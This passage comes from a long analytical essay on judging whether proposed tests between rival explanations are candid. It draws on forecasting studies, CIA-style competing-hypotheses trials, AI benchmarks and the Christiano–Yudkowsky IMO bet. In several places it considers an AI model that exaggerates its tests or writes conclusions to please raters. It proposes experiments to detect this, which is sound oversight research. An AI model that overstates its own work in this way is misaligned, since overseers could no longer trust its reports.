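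People may also misjudge what will change their forecasts. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because governments were paying more attention. As a result, the group's median fell by 5 points, which was more than the shift expected from the best crux by 2030.

With 11 people on each side, chance also affects the rankings. The researchers drew thousands of simulated groups from the participants to see how often the order of the questions would change. A few leading questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The second study had only eight forecasters, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so their scores may not hold for people who are more worried.

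Searching for tests acceptable to everyone can also lead away from the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. It explains that one theory may make a confident prediction about an experiment while the others need extra assumptions to predict anything, so the theorists may settle on tests that concern only minor parts of their theories.

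### What a low score shows about the author

Honest people often propose tests with low scores. The participants in the first study had eight weeks, paid time and encouragement to find good cruxes, yet six of their questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release. Another was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. The researchers had expected some of these six to matter.

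A low score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose that half of all authors are candid, and that 70% of their tests score low, compared with 90% of other authors' tests. A low score then reduces the chance that an author is candid from 50% to 44%. A high score raises it to 75%, though a high score also reflects skill. If every test anyone can think of scores low, the scores support an author's statement that no good test is known.

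How an author describes a weak test is more revealing. Suppose an author proposes watching the model for longer, and the result would raise their confidence in reading A only from 50% to 52%. Stating those numbers is candid, while writing that the observation "would help decide between A and B" is an exaggeration. A single exaggeration proves little, because an honest author may have misjudged the test, as forecasters do when they have ten minutes to think. But a developer can collect hundreds of conclusions written by one model, ask independent experts to score the tests, and see whether the model's errors mostly make its tests look better than they are.

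## Whether listing rivals and tests goes with better reasoning

Naming a test might do some good even if nobody runs it. Working out what each rival reading predicts may help an author judge the existing evidence better. Even if it doesn't, careful reasoners may be more likely to do this work, which would still give readers some reason to trust a conclusion that names rivals and a test. Intelligence agencies have taught a version of this practice for years, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. Experiments on AI models have measured several of the skills it requires.

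### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), designed a method for analysts who have to choose between explanations on patchy evidence. The agency published it in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer explains that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They overlook the fact that most of this evidence would also support other answers. Heuer's remedy, known as ACH, has eight steps:

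1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
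5. Rank the hypotheses, mainly by how much evidence counts against each.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest things are not going as expected.

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness. In his worked example, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every answer, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate. In the deception example, the fall from 20% to 4% fits both A and B, so an analyst using ACH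 would remove it from the table and look for other evidence. Step 8 then comes close to naming a test that would separate A from B.

Many people blamed poor intelligence work for the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2004, a US law required the use of structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work. Heuer had described ACH as proven, and an official US handbook later called it highly effective without citing any evidence.

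### What happened when people used it

A trial published in 2018 tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to take ACH training and then use the method on the task. The others used any approach they liked and took the training afterwards.

Each analyst read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts estimated how likely a detained person was to belong to each tribe. They had exact figures for 12 characteristics, such as the share of each tribe that spoke a certain language. From these figures, the researchers could calculate the right answers, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

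| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the right one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst thought each characteristic was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

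Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average, so neither group did well.

The last row supports Heuer's central idea, because the analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which facts helped to tell the tribes apart. But this skill didn't lead them to better answers. Among analysts who didn't use ACH, those who judged the facts best also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but among ACH users there was almost no such link. So even when an ACH user had correctly listed the most useful evidence, a reader would have learned little from that list about whether the conclusion was right.

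The scoring rule may be at fault, because ACH ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them and gives little or no credit for evidence in their favour. Suppose an analyst rates each item from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for). A hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 scores −2, and ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, which scores −1. Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it concerned universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Few single facts could rule out the claim that a particular country is developing a nuclear weapon. Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%.

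In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the same analysts' written working. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) recount in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that analysts who used ACH were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. Their final conclusions also agreed less often with the judgements they had just made. When naming future indicators, they were as likely to choose events that could confirm their view as events that could count against it.

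The trial compared a strict procedure for considering rivals with a looser one, so its results don't show that considering rivals is useless. The other group's instructions were to compare all the hypotheses, name the most useful evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Without any prompting, 80% of them drew up a table like Heuer's.

That trial also used precise and perfectly reliable figures, which analysts rarely have. Karvetski and Mandel, who had both worked on it, gave 227 Canadian graduates a messier task. In each of six cases, participants estimated how likely a graffiti suspect was to be a gang member and how likely to be a street artist. The evidence was a background check with a verbal conclusion, such as "likely", and two informants with ratings for reliability and credibility. Participants had already said what probability they gave each of these terms, so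 the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent with their own reading of the evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel found no advantage for ACH on any measure. The cases came in mirrored pairs, in which the evidence for "gang member" in one case was the evidence for "street artist" in the other, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. People using ACH missed a perfect swap by 22 points on average and people not using it by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance.

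The ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When a participant thought an informant's claims were no better than a coin toss, a claim from that informant still received about 30% of the weight of a fully reliable one. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect these ratings from the other group, so ACH may not have caused the mistake. The ACH users also received only a one-slide overview and instructions at each step, much less than a real training course.

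A later experiment suggests that layout matters. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university 12 pieces of evidence about two hypotheses. Some saw Heuer's table, some saw the table turned on its side, with one hypothesis per row, and some read plain text. The researchers designed the evidence so that anyone who counted only the supporting pieces would choose the hypothesis that all 12 pieces together favored less. Most people who saw Heuer's table or the text chose that hypothesis, while most who saw the sideways table did not. Readers of the sideways table could consider everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next.

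The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, to see whether people without ACH training have the bias ACH is meant to correct. Most did not have it. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, and 19% counted only support. The remaining nine people counted only evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately, compared with three of the nine. Nine people are too few to show much, but the result does not support Heuer's rule.

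In all these trials, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so participants never had to think of a rival or design an experiment. Studies of AI models come closer to testing those skills.

### Seven models look for a hidden fault

In a simulation, researchers can calculate which experiments would separate which explanations, including experiments that nobody ran. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used 60 simulated organisms. Each had 20 genes that influenced one another, three outside signals and three measurable traits. Each also had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switched off. A model could run up to 31 experiments, in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes or switched on signals. It had to name the fault before it could try to return the traits to normal.

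The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better. Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but scored only 55% for identifying the fault. A model can restore health without identifying the fault because adjusting a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the network.

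Often, several faults could explain the first measurements. The models were only slightly better than chance at choosing experiments that separate these rival explanations. In the 43 organisms where some experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, 24.1% of the models' choices did so, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. The models didn't know the true fault, so nobody could expect a score near 100%.

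In 91% of sessions on these organisms, the model ran at least one separating experiment before naming a fault, but it was right in only 30% of those sessions, so poor choice of experiments was not the main reason for the wrong answers. To find out why the models were wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven the same material from earlier investigations and asked which of two possible faults it supported.

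| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One informative result, with each fault's prediction | 97–100% |
| One uninformative result, with each fault's prediction | 30–53% |
| A full record of experiments, with each fault's predictions | 88–100% |
| The same record without the predictions | 51–74% |

Given the predictions, the models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it. Without the predictions, they had to work out what each fault would have done, and their accuracy fell sharply. The lowest score was 51%, about the same as a coin toss. The models could answer "undetermined", but did so only once in 301 answers to the version without predictions.

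This is the best evidence so far that an explicit conclusion can help even when nobody runs the test it proposes. Writing "if A is right, expect 4%; if B is right, expect 20%" gives readers the predictions, which these models found hardest to work out, so a later reader who comes across a relevant result could interpret it easily. But the predictions in the experiment came from the simulator and were correct. An author who can't derive predictions reliably would pass on wrong ones, and readers would use those just as easily.

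For the items in the table's second row, the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, so the right answer was "undetermined". But the models usually chose whichever prediction was numerically nearer to the result. When given a working hypothesis and asked whether to keep it, they abandoned it because of an uninformative result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. A model with this habit could sincerely propose a test whose outcome wouldn't help decide between A and B.

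Models named the fault correctly in 71% of the sessions in which they had pushed the faulty part both up and down, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Seeing opposite changes may have made the cause clearer. Or the models may have already singled out the right part as the likely fault and tested it more thoroughly for that reason, in which case pushing it both ways would reflect good reasoning without causing it. Gogleva and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Within a given model, running more experiments made no difference.

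In 7 of the 60 organisms, at least one rival fault would have produced the same results as the true one in every permitted experiment. The honest conclusion in these cases was that no permitted experiment could settle the diagnosis. But the task required a single diagnosis, so it did not measure whether models would report this if allowed to. The models could still be right by luck or judgement, and were in 12% of these sessions.

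### Describing a difference and designing a test for it

*Beyond Accuracy*, the chemistry benchmark of Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), separates two easily confused skills. An author may be able to explain how two hypotheses differ yet be unable to think of an experiment that would reveal the difference.

The benchmark has 200 simulated reactions in which a catalyst turns one substance into another. For each reaction, the model has five rounds to find the right mechanism among 20 candidates. In each round it chooses the starting amounts of the ingredients, and a program reports how well every mechanism fits the results so far. Kuroki and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Several of these models have successors.

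The two Gemini models and Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than two automatic methods, one of which spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as that method, and the other five models did worse.

Two AI judges then scored 1,200 samples of the models' reasoning on four steps. All the models were good at updating their list of plausible mechanisms, and most could describe how the mechanisms differed. The models varied much more in designing an experiment to expose the difference and in predicting its result under each mechanism. The most accurate models did well on all four steps, while weaker ones often managed only the first two.

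Two samples on the same reaction show what the judges were looking for. Both listed the same plausible mechanisms. In the better one, the model proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, because one mechanism needs an extra molecule of it and should slow down or stall, while two others should keep going. In the weaker one, the model correctly observed that the catalyst becomes permanently active in one mechanism but can switch back in another. It then proposed adding finished product to see whether the system would "reset", although the product has no direct connection with that difference, and predicted only that the product might affect one mechanism and not the other. This resembles the vague test of the deception result, except that here the model was not being rewarded for pleasing two camps.

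Two researchers with chemistry training scored 60 of the samples without seeing the judges' scores. Their average scores for the ten models correlated closely with the judges' on predictions (0.86 and 0.92). On experimental design, one researcher's scores also correlated well (0.82), but the other's correlated less (0.58, with a margin of error that includes zero). The claim that weaker models design poorer tests is therefore less secure than the claim that they make vaguer predictions.

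Kuroki and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the form improves reasoning. They explicitly told nine of the models to go through all four steps. The judges' scores for predictions rose in all nine, but the scores for experimental design changed less, rising for some models and falling for others. Changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5, and all were small enough to be due to chance. Asking for explicit predictions made the reasoning look better without clearly making the models better at finding the mechanism. Training on rubrics could do more than a prompt, since it can change a model's abilities.

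The instruction may also have made the predictions less useful as a sign of ability. Under the ordinary prompt, models with higher prediction scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.74. When every model was told to write predictions, the correlation was 0.59, with a margin of error that included zero. The correlation for experimental design stayed very high at 0.97. With so few models, the drop for predictions could be chance, but we would expect it if explicit predictions indicate an author's ability only when authors are free to leave them out. Experimental design remained informative because an instruction could not produce a good experiment so easily.

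### Rivals that models leave out

A well-designed test between readings A and B can still mislead readers if the author has missed a third reading, C. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many valid explanations a model can find when there are many, using puzzles for which a computer can list every valid answer.

In one puzzle, the model is given a view of block towers from above and must work out how they might look from the side. With three towers, each one to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view. In other puzzles, the model must find every causal diagram that fits a set of experiments, or every logical rule that fits a set of genetic results. It gets as many attempts as there are valid answers.

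The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. On the smaller tower and diagram puzzles, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly all the valid answers. Chen and colleagues then gave these three models larger versions of the puzzles, with 125 or 160 valid answers. Every answer the models gave was valid, but they kept repeating answers and so found only 58% to 79% of them. On the hardest logic puzzles, the seven models found between 11% and 48% of the valid answers.

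The figures for the larger puzzles are less poor than they may seem. Drawing 160 times at random, with replacement, from 160 valid answers would miss any given answer with probability (1 − 1/160)¹⁶⁰, or about 37%, and so would find about 63% of them on average. But the models' input included their earlier attempts, so they had the information to avoid repeats.

The omissions also followed a pattern. In a separate analysis of the logic puzzles, no model found any valid rule with more than three logical operations. When the researchers asked for rules at each level of complexity in turn, four models found some of these, and Grok-4 found 17%. But three of the seven models then found fewer rules overall. Giving models three times as many attempts did not reliably help.

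If models treat research results in the same way, they will tend to offer the simplest readings and leave out mixed ones. For the deception result, a model might list A and B but omit the possibility that training removed part of the tendency and also taught the trained model to recognise tests. A reader might then suspect the author of hiding an awkward alternative that the author had not thought of. However, real research conclusions usually have far fewer serious rivals than these puzzles, so a model that misses some of a puzzle's dozens of valid block arrangements may still think of a third explanation for an experiment.

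### Telling inability from faking

These studies offer an innocent explanation for many bad tests. A model can state two readings correctly and try to separate them, but still propose an experiment that fails to do so because it can't work out what each reading predicts. People make similar mistakes, as the participants who gave weight to worthless informants did.

Lack of ability can also produce errors that make the author's work look better than it is. In the gene-network study, the models rarely misread an informative result when they had the predictions, but they often mistook an uninformative result for evidence. A model with the same weakness would overrate its own tests more often than it underrated them, even if it was not trying to impress anyone. So if a developer finds that a model's tests are usually worse than the model makes them sound, the developer needs a comparison, such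 as the same model before it was trained on raters' approval.

Several experiments could help to distinguish the explanations. Nobody appears to have run them on named tests.

| Experiment | What to expect if the model lacks the skill | What to expect if it writes to please raters |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model correct predictions for each reading and a list of possible experiments | It chooses much better tests | Its tests improve only if better ones please raters more |
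| Compare tests written for raters with tests written for a program that calculates how well they separate the readings | Both sets are equally poor | The tests written for the program are better |
| Train copies of the model to believe that graders do, or do not, run the tests it names | The tests are equally poor in both copies | The copy that expects graders to run them names better tests |
| Ask the model, in a separate conversation, to find faults in its own bad tests | It finds few | It finds many |

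An honest author might also work harder on a test that somebody was going to run. So if the copy that expects checking wrote better tests, that would show that the other copy could have done better, but not that it meant to deceive. The other copy might have learned to stop as soon as a test looked good enough.

The last experiment needs a comparison with other authors' tests. Suppose the model can spot the fault in half of the bad tests that other authors write. If it had checked its own tests as carefully, it would have removed most of those whose faults it could see, so it should find few faults in the rest. If it can still spot the fault in half of its own bad tests, it probably either didn't check them or noticed the faults and left the tests in. To separate these possibilities, researchers could tell the model to check each test before submitting it. If the same bad tests still appeared,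 and the model still found fault with them when asked later, carelessness would become a much less likely explanation.

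## Whether named tests are run, and whether camps accept the results

An author whose proposed test is never run may look insincere, but that suspicion is fair only if tests proposed by sincere authors are usually run more often. Two studies have tracked the suggestions for "future work" that researchers make near the end of their papers. Few of these suggestions are tests that would separate rival readings, but they seem to be the closest thing anyone has counted.

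### How often anyone takes up a proposal

Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, tracked suggestions for future work in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. They used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions from 23,113 papers published between 1979 and 2025. For each suggestion, they looked for later papers that cited the original or covered a similar topic, and the model judged from the abstracts whether any had done what was suggested. Later papers addressed 50% of the suggestions, counting partial and adjacent work.

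That figure is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of 200 suggestions, and the stricter one accepted only 73% of the model's positive verdicts, which would lower the figure from 50% to about 37%. The more lenient checker accepted 79%, and also saw follow-up in 46% of the near misses that the model had rejected. So the figure depends a good deal on what counts as addressing a suggestion. The study also doesn't estimate how often later papers would match a suggestion by coincidence. NLP is a busy field, and researchers will try many of the obvious next steps whether or not an earlier paper proposed them.

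Among the suggestions that later papers addressed, the median wait was two years, and 79% had follow-up within five. Only 3% took six to ten years, but 18% took longer. This pattern is odd, and some of the longest waits may come from wrong publication dates or from papers that reached the same topic independently.

Suggestions for applying a method to a practical task were followed up most often, at 65.8%, and suggestions for fixing a limitation of the paper itself least often, at 44.7%. A test between two readings of a paper's own result mostly belongs with the limitations, so it probably has a below-average chance of being followed up. Papers that shared no author with the original accounted for 93% of the follow-up.

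Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, reached a far lower figure. They found 129 suggestions in the 27 papers from the 2019 meeting of SOUPS, a conference on how people use security and privacy tools. They then examined 978 later publications that cited those papers. Seven of these publications carried out eight of the 129 suggestions, or 6%.

### Why the two figures differ

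Differences in follow-up time explain little of the gap. The SOUPS papers had a little over four years to attract follow-up, whereas some NLP papers had decades. But about three-quarters of the NLP follow-up came within four years, so a four-year limit would lower the NLP figure only from 50% to about 38%.

The treatment of vague suggestions doesn't explain it either. Boriceanu and colleagues told their model to discard remarks such as "future work is needed" that didn't name the work. Suray and colleagues kept 31 suggestions they considered broad or ambiguous. Two of those 31 were carried out, as were six of the other 98, a rate of about 6% for each group. With so few cases this proves little, but it goes against the researchers' view that vague suggestions attract less follow-up because they are hard to act on. It may also be easier to match a later study to a vague suggestion.

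The counting rule probably matters most. To count toward the SOUPS figure, a later paper had to cite the original, do what it suggested with at most minor changes, and acknowledge the suggestion. One SOUPS paper on a login method called for studies of a broader population. A later team recruited people aged 26 to 82 and said that earlier samples had been too narrow, so its paper counted. Another team cited a paper on older adults' privacy and did what it had suggested, but their work didn't count because they didn't mention the suggestion. Suray and colleagues found that such unacknowledged overlap was the most common form of follow-up.

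The NLP figure therefore estimates how often somebody later works on roughly the proposed topic, while the SOUPS figure estimates how often somebody visibly acts on the proposal. For separating tests, the criterion behind the SOUPS figure of 6% is too strict, because it doesn't matter whether the people who run a test credit its inventor. But the NLP method is too loose. If a later team gave the model from the deception example 500 more questions in the old style, the NLP method might well count that as follow-up, though those questions couldn't separate reading A from reading B.

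### What an unrun test says about its author

Even by the generous count, half of all suggestions came to nothing, so an unrun test is only weak evidence that its author wasn't candid. As an invented example, suppose that half of all authors are candid, and that within five years somebody runs 30% of the candid authors' tests and 5% of the others'. If a test is still unrun after five years, the chance that its author is candid falls from 50% to 42%. If somebody has run it, the chance rises to 86%. Whenever most candid authors' tests go unrun, a reader learns much more about an author's candor from a test that was run than from one that wasn't.

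Suray and colleagues suggest several reasons why authors propose work they won't do. Some may keep their best ideas to themselves and publish only loose versions, so that rivals can't do the work first. Others may announce a study to discourage competitors. Still others may mention future work to calm a critical reviewer, which comes close to a faked test. The researchers didn't ask the authors, so these are guesses, but human authors evidently have motives to name tests for show even though they aren't trained on raters' scores.

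In eight of the 129 suggestions, authors said they would do the work themselves. Suray and colleagues counted none of these eight as carried out, but their counting rule missed some authors who followed their own suggestions without saying so.

Other people do most of the follow-up, so an author's intentions may matter less than they seem to. If an author proposes rewriting the deception questions without meaning to do it, but publishes the questions and the scoring method, another group can run the test in a week. If a sincere author keeps the questions private, no outsider can run it. A fair comparison would set a model's record against that of people who work on similar problems with similar access, but nobody appears to have made one. If outsiders ran 10% of the tests proposed by each, the unrun 90% would not be evidence that the model's proposals were insincere.

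### Two theories of consciousness meet the same data

Running a test doesn't guarantee that the camps will accept the result. One of the most careful tests compared two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to many other regions. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the human brain.

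Supporters of both theories began planning a joint experiment in 2018 with researchers from neither camp. They published their predictions before seeing the data. The Cogitate Consortium reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, including through electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy.

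| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | The front of the brain has to be included | The back is enough, and adding the front doesn't help | The front revealed the kind of picture, such as face or object, but not which way it faced. The back revealed both. |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | A burst of activity at the front when it appears, and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture. The second burst at the front was mostly absent. |
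| Which regions synchronise? | The front and the visual areas, briefly | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture lasts | There was some brief synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony within the back. |

Workspace theory did badly on the second question and integrated information theory on the third, and both failures concerned central claims. According to workspace theory, the front of the brain broadcasts each change in what a person sees, so the disappearance of a picture should trigger a broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on areas at the back of the brain acting as a whole, so those areas should stay connected for as long as the experience lasts.

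Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of workspace theory pointed out that the participants had no reason to care when a picture vanished, so they may not have become conscious of its disappearance. Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the electrodes covered too little of the visual areas to detect the synchrony. Each camp blamed an auxiliary assumption, as Duhem would have expected. Both had accepted the design in advance, so their excuses are less convincing, though they could still be true.

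Other researchers doubted that the predictions tested the theories at all. In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its results, 124 people signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised how the experiment was carried out but argued that its predictions had little logical connection to the theory's core ideas. If they were right, the results would be weak evidence for or against the theory.

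The experiment still changed what each camp has to defend. Supporters of workspace theory could previously cite a second burst as a natural consequence of the theory, but now they have to explain why it was missing, and their explanation leads to another test. If participants ignored the picture's disappearance because it didn't matter to them, asking them to press a button when it vanishes should bring the burst back, although researchers would have to separate the burst from activity caused by pressing the button. If the electrodes were too sparse, denser coverage should reveal the synchrony. Camps that run these follow-up tests are making slow progress, unless they respond to each result with a new excuse and no new prediction, which is what Lakatos condemned.

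Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, found it easier to admit that he had lost a bet. In 1998, he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would discover a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023, at the event where the consortium presented its first results. Everyone could see that the deadline had passed without agreement on a signature. Losing the bet didn't require Koch to abandon a theory, and it didn't favour either of the two theories.

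### A gold medal for an AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, also chose an event with a deadline. Christiano expected AI to transform the world fairly gradually, with weaker systems causing large economic changes before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected a more sudden change. In November 2021, they looked for a nearer event to which they would assign different odds.

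Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a suitable bet. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students each try to solve six very hard problems.

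In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% after Yudkowsky didn't revise it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that outcome.

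In July 2025, Google DeepMind (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*) and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results from general language models at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

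Before the contest, Christiano had published detailed terms for conceding. They were on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours, and give complete proofs. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. After the announcements, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that results mean little if nobody knows how much time and help the AI had, or how much selection was involved. Christiano's terms covered much of this, though outsiders had only OpenAI's account of how its model had worked.

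A precise rule had already prevented one argument over which problem was hardest. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which the company described as the hardest of that contest. But Christiano had written that problem 3 would count as the hardest whenever it was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was in algebra. Both conditions were met in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3.

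Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's terms required an AI built before the July contest. Christiano admitted that they might have been predicting different events, and would have given a probability of about 10% if companies had until December to attempt the problems. The July results made this difference irrelevant. According to a comment on Christiano's original post, the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky does not appear to have said publicly how much he thinks the result proved.

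### How far the medal should move an observer

If the two forecasts fairly represent the two views, the likelihood ratio is 16% / 8% = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit of evidence. An observer who began with even odds should move to 67% for Yudkowsky's view. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% / 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the observer would have moved only to 52% for Christiano's view.

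This was a poor test before the outcome was known. The outcome was gold, but gold had only a 12% chance on average, so the observer had been more likely to end up with the smaller update. The expected information gain was about 0.011 bits, compared with 0.19 for the rewritten deception questions. Christiano and Yudkowsky were unusually clear about what they expected, yet they could only find a test from which an observer would probably learn almost nothing.

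An update to 67% is still too large, because the forecasts were partly guesses about a mathematics contest. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that neither man had studied the question much and proposed a ratio of about 1.05, which would move the observer only to 51%. Christiano largely agreed that updating very little would be reasonable. He later added that he had first thought gold was out of reach by 2025, but raised his odds within a week just by looking at past problems. Yudkowsky had also picked the topic because Christiano's forecast looked most extreme there, so the gap between their forecasts partly reflects that choice.

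Suppose such doubts lead us to attribute only a quarter of the eight-point gap to the men's views on AI progress. Those views alone would then imply forecasts of about 11% and 13%, and a gold medal would move the observer from 50% to 54%. That seems a sensible estimate, though choosing a quarter is a judgement.

The unsolved problem complicates even this. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold. Christiano's figures then give 8% − 4% = 4% for the actual outcome, gold without the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast for the hardest problem is missing, so we can't say exactly how much the full result proved. If he would have given 8%, his figure for the actual outcome is also 8%, and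 the ratio is still 2. If he would have given 12%, his figure is 4%, the ratio is 1, and the result favours neither man.

Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid final rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These updates correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3, so he expected to learn more about AI from the result than observers should learn about whose judgement to trust. He thought the medal would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people already work, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. That question was close to the centre of the dispute, and the two men had found no test for it.

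### Old forecasts and new evidence

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' medal was nearly uninformative. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, has a difficulty scale that runs from 5 to 50 for these problems. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had already reported in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. The July result therefore mainly showed that the models were reliable enough to get five proofs right in a single submission. Their failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress.

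This is compatible with giving Yudkowsky a point, because Epoch AI asks what someone who already knew the spring's results should have learned in July. The forecasts date from 2021 and 2022, and much of the evidence against Christiano's low odds arrived between then and July. A copy of the market page captured before the contest shows a 45% chance of gold. Christiano wrote there that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Someone who had already updated on this evidence had less to learn from the medal, but that doesn't change how the original forecasts should be scored.

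The argument about difficulty does matter for the reason behind Christiano's forecast. His main worry had been that a traditional theorem-proving program might win gold in a year with suitable problems, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. Epoch AI notes that another company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a model that writes formal proofs. But Google and OpenAI used general language models, which counts against him, although the problem they failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics. Each camp can cite part of the result in its favor, as in the consciousness experiment.

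### Telling a slow test from a useless one

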